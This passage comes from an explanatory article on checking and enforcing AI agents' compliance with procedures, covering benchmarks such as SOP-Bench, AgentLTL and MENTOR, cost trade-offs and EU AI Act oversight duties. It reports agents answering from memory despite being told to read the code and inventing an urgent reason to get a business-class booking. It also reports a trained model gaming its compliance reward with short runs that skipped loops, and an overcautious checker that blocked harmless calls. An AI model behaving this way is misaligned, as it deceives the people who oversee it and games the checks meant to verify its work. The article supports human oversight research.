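An agent's written account is a poor basis for an audit, since Shin's raters recognised none of the compliant sessions from text alone. Logs are more reliable but take more work to use, because someone has to store them, protect any personal data in them and write a program that checks the right part of the log for each rule.

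*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in how SOP-Bench scores its patient-intake tasks, in which the agent has to look up details such as the patient's insurance status and enter them in a registration tool. The simulated tool returned the correct stored answer whatever the agent entered, and the scoring program checked only what the tools returned. Among the runs that passed, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration with details that didn't match the lookups. A log check therefore needs to compare what the agent entered with what it had found, not just confirm that it used both tools.

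An agent can also pass a check on its answers without doing the required work. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 software projects. They told the models to read the code rather than rely on memory. A program then checked whether every file and name in an answer appeared in code the model had opened. Gemma-4-31B answered 49% of the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers passed this check.

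The check fails an answer if it contains even one unsupported name, so a failed answer doesn't mean that the model read nothing. Refusals pass because they contain no names to check. When a stricter prompt told Gemma to refuse if it couldn't find the answer in the code, the share of its answers that passed rose by 12 percentage points, but 71% of the passing answers were refusals. Counting refusals separately would reveal this.

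### Correcting the agent during a session

Software can also check each action before the agent carries it out, so the agent can correct its course. In Shin's file-reading experiment, one correcting message was enough in all 30 sessions that started with the plain prompt. In July 2026, Elkoussy and Perez published a broader test of automatic corrections.

The procedures came from 12 templates, such as processing every item in a list or repeating a step until a total reaches a target. Each template had five difficulty levels, and the procedures took between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so prior knowledge of the tools couldn't help a model.

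The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One example is that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is:

score = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

If a procedure has three rules weighted 4, 3 and 1, an agent that breaks only the first scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. A score of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean that 74% of runs followed the whole procedure.

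Elkoussy and Perez ran seven open models 360 times each in three settings. In the first, they only scored the finished run. In the second, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but the agent could insist on making the call. In the third, the software also ended the run if the agent repeatedly broke the same rule. The table gives the average compliance score and the share of correct answers.

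| Model | Score: no enforcement | Score: warnings | Score: forced stops | Correct: no enforcement | Correct: warnings | Correct: forced stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
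| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Warnings raised the compliance score in five of the seven models and lowered the share of correct answers in five. Three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were in both groups. The average share of correct answers still rose by 2 points because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved a lot.

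With forced stops, the average compliance score was slightly lower than with no enforcement (0.75 against 0.76), and the average share of correct answers fell from 65% to 52%. An agent whose run ends early can't complete the remaining steps, and the missed steps count against it.

The effects of enforcement also differed between procedure templates. On two of the more complex templates, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 37% of answers right with no enforcement, 17% with forced stops and 40% with warnings. On three templates with loops, warnings raised its share of correct answers by 25 to 30 percentage points. On at least one template, every model did well in all three settings, so enforcement made little difference.

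Compliance also varied by template. Without enforcement, Gemma-4-26B averaged 0.62 overall but scored 0.97 on a template for selecting items from a list. But compliance scores typically varied by less than 5 points across the five difficulty levels. The kind of procedure therefore seems to have mattered more than its length, although the rules also differed between templates.

Elkoussy and Perez don't have a general explanation of when enforcement helps. They also warn that stopping an agent partway through a real transaction can do harm, for example by leaving a payment recorded in one system but not in another. This risk didn't arise with the arithmetic tools they used.

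### Guiding the agent to a permitted step

Blocking an action is more useful if the agent also learns what it may do instead. MENTOR, which Anand and colleagues published in October 2026, turns a written manual into software that does both. It works in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into formal rules. A second AI agent writes test cases from the manual, and the two revise their work until the rules give the expected verdicts or they reach a limit on the number of attempts.
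2. A program works out which tool calls would make compliance impossible in each situation, and which would bring the agent closer to finishing.
3. During a session, a small language model turns free text, such as the user's request, into fixed labels. The program then applies the rules to each call.

In one example, a user requests a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason. The manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking. It allows business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is available. If the agent tries to book immediately, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests checking the distance. If the agent then tries to book business class, MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. Without this guidance, agents often invented an urgent reason.

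MENTOR can also enforce steps that an agent might leave out, by preventing the agent from finishing until every required step is done. Elkoussy and Perez checked requirements like archiving a report only after the session ended, because no program can determine partway through that an agent will never do a step.

Anand and colleagues tested the system on eight domains from three benchmarks. They left SOP-Bench's two domains out of the main results because the benchmark's scoring was flawed. The table gives the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five runs, with and without MENTOR's written feedback. Sneaky Sasquatch is a fictional setting in which the agent treats patients.

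| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Results improved in every row, though Haiku's 3-point gain in retail is well within the margin of error. But the differences between domains remained. The gap between GPT-5.4 mini's best and worst domains shrank from 41 points to 37, while Haiku's grew from 41 to 46. A failure can also mean that the agent never finished the task, so these figures don't measure compliance alone.

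The gains were largest for weak models in the banking and healthcare domains. Llama 3.1 never succeeded in all five runs of a task on its own, but with MENTOR it did so on 76% of banking tasks and 85% of healthcare tasks. Qwen3.6 rose from 82% to 90% in banking and from 87% to 92% in healthcare. Anand and colleagues didn't test any frontier model as the agent.

MENTOR also failed in one Sneaky Sasquatch task, where it blocked Llama 3.1 from giving a patient food before checking the inventory. The agent ignored the suggestion to check, kept trying blocked calls and left the patient untreated. A second version of MENTOR, which changes the probabilities of the words the model writes in its tool calls, solved this task. That version works only when the operator can access those probabilities, and with stronger agents it generally did worse than written feedback.

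How well enforcement works can also differ between tasks. When general-purpose open models replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the labeller, the share of Sneaky Sasquatch tasks on which Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts fell from 70% to 7% or less. On retail tasks, the same replacements made little difference (35–44%, compared with 39% for GPT-4.1 mini). A team that tested only on retail tasks would have missed the problem.

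Poor enforcement can be worse than none. Anand and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, which uses another AI model to check each call. It lowered Qwen3's single-run success rate in the operations domain from 62% to 34%. In one airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the agent to get the user's confirmation.

### When to instruct, audit or enforce

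The right choice depends mainly on how much harm a skipped step can do and whether anyone can undo it.

| Choice | Main costs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | Almost none | Omissions that are harmless or easy to see |
| Instruction with audits | Reviewers' time, and violations come to light late | Mistakes that people can still repair |
| Correction during the session | A working monitor, extra steps and sometimes worse results | Steps the agent can still go back and do |
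| Enforcement in software | Writing and maintaining the rules, and wrongly blocked work | Irreversible acts that software can recognise |

For minor rules, software enforcement makes sense if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose an agent leaves out a required changelog entry in 10% of 200 refactoring sessions a month, and each omission takes 15 minutes to fix. The fixes take five hours a month, so a check that takes ten hours to write makes up that time in two months if it rarely blocks correct work. A single unapproved deletion of customer records could cost far more than the software to prevent it, so enforcement makes sense there even if the agent almost always asks first.

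Running the software can be cheap. MENTOR's labelling cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task with GPT-4.1, and Anand and colleagues used a $100-a-month Claude subscription to translate the manuals into formal rules. Making sure the rules are right takes more work. When weaker models did the translation, the share of operations tasks on which Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs fell from 64% to as low as 34%. Someone who knows the procedure should therefore review the rules before the software starts blocking anything.

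If an agent follows a minor rule reliably when writing new code but not when refactoring, a team can enforce the rule only for refactoring. This also limits the side effects of enforcement, which lowered the share of correct answers for some of the strongest models that Elkoussy and Perez tested.

This kind of software can't enforce some rules. A program can require a reason in a log entry but can't easily check whether the reason is honest, and it can't reliably assess whether an agent has been gently challenging. MENTOR checks only tool calls, not what the agent tells people. For rules like these, the realistic options are clear instructions and audits.

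### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Telling an agent to ask before acting is probably a weak way to meet this requirement, because the person's chance to intervene then depends on the agent following the instruction.

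*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

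Neither article sets a minimum compliance rate or requires separate results for each kind of task. Technical standards may eventually add detail, but the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

### Whether better models will remove the problem

One objection to all this work is that better models will soon follow rules on every task. Some evidence supports this. Training by Yakovleva and colleagues raised one model's compliance with six rules to 97%, which leaves little room for compliance to differ between common kinds of task.

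A model could comply 99% of the time on average and still never comply on a kind of task that makes up 1% of its work. If those tasks involve deleting data, the average is a poor measure of the risk. Rare failures also take more sessions to find, so testing gets harder as models improve.

A model that is better at the work isn't necessarily better at following procedures. When Elkoussy and Perez tested models without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the full order of steps. Qwen3-Next-80B gave the right answer in only 43% of runs but passed 69% of those checks.

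Training on procedures can also improve a model's average performance while making it worse on particular tasks. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B using their compliance score as the reward. The model's average score on the main benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. But in a separate set of tests, its score on one procedure with nested loops fell from 0.96 to 0.56. This result comes from only seven test cases, and Elkoussy and Perez attribute the earlier high score to short runs that satisfied the rules without carrying out the loops.

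Better models are still a good reason to review the controls. A team can test each new model on the tasks where compliance was worst and remove checks that are no longer worth keeping. For irreversible acts, it should keep the approval step in software, since passing a test can't rule out a rare failure.

### Whether a minimum compliance rate is enough

Another objection, which is largely correct, is that layered oversight doesn't need equal compliance, only a high enough minimum. If an agent takes each of two steps at least 90% of the time on every kind of task, and the omissions are independent within each kind, it skips both at most 1% of the time. That limit holds even if compliance is 91% on some tasks and 100% on others.

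But compliance has to meet the minimum even on the worst task, and an average can't show whether it does. In the earlier example, the agent took each step 90% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on a fifth of the tasks. A team therefore still needs to test, but as the objection implies, it can concentrate on the tasks most likely to fall below the minimum and doesn't have to measure every difference above it.

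It is harder to establish that failures on two steps are independent, because an agent that has lost track of its instructions may skip both the tests and the request for review in the same session. If the two omissions always happen together, requiring at least 90% compliance with each step guarantees only that the agent skips both at most 10% of the time. Having software run the tests removes this dependence, because they then run even if the agent forgets its instructions.
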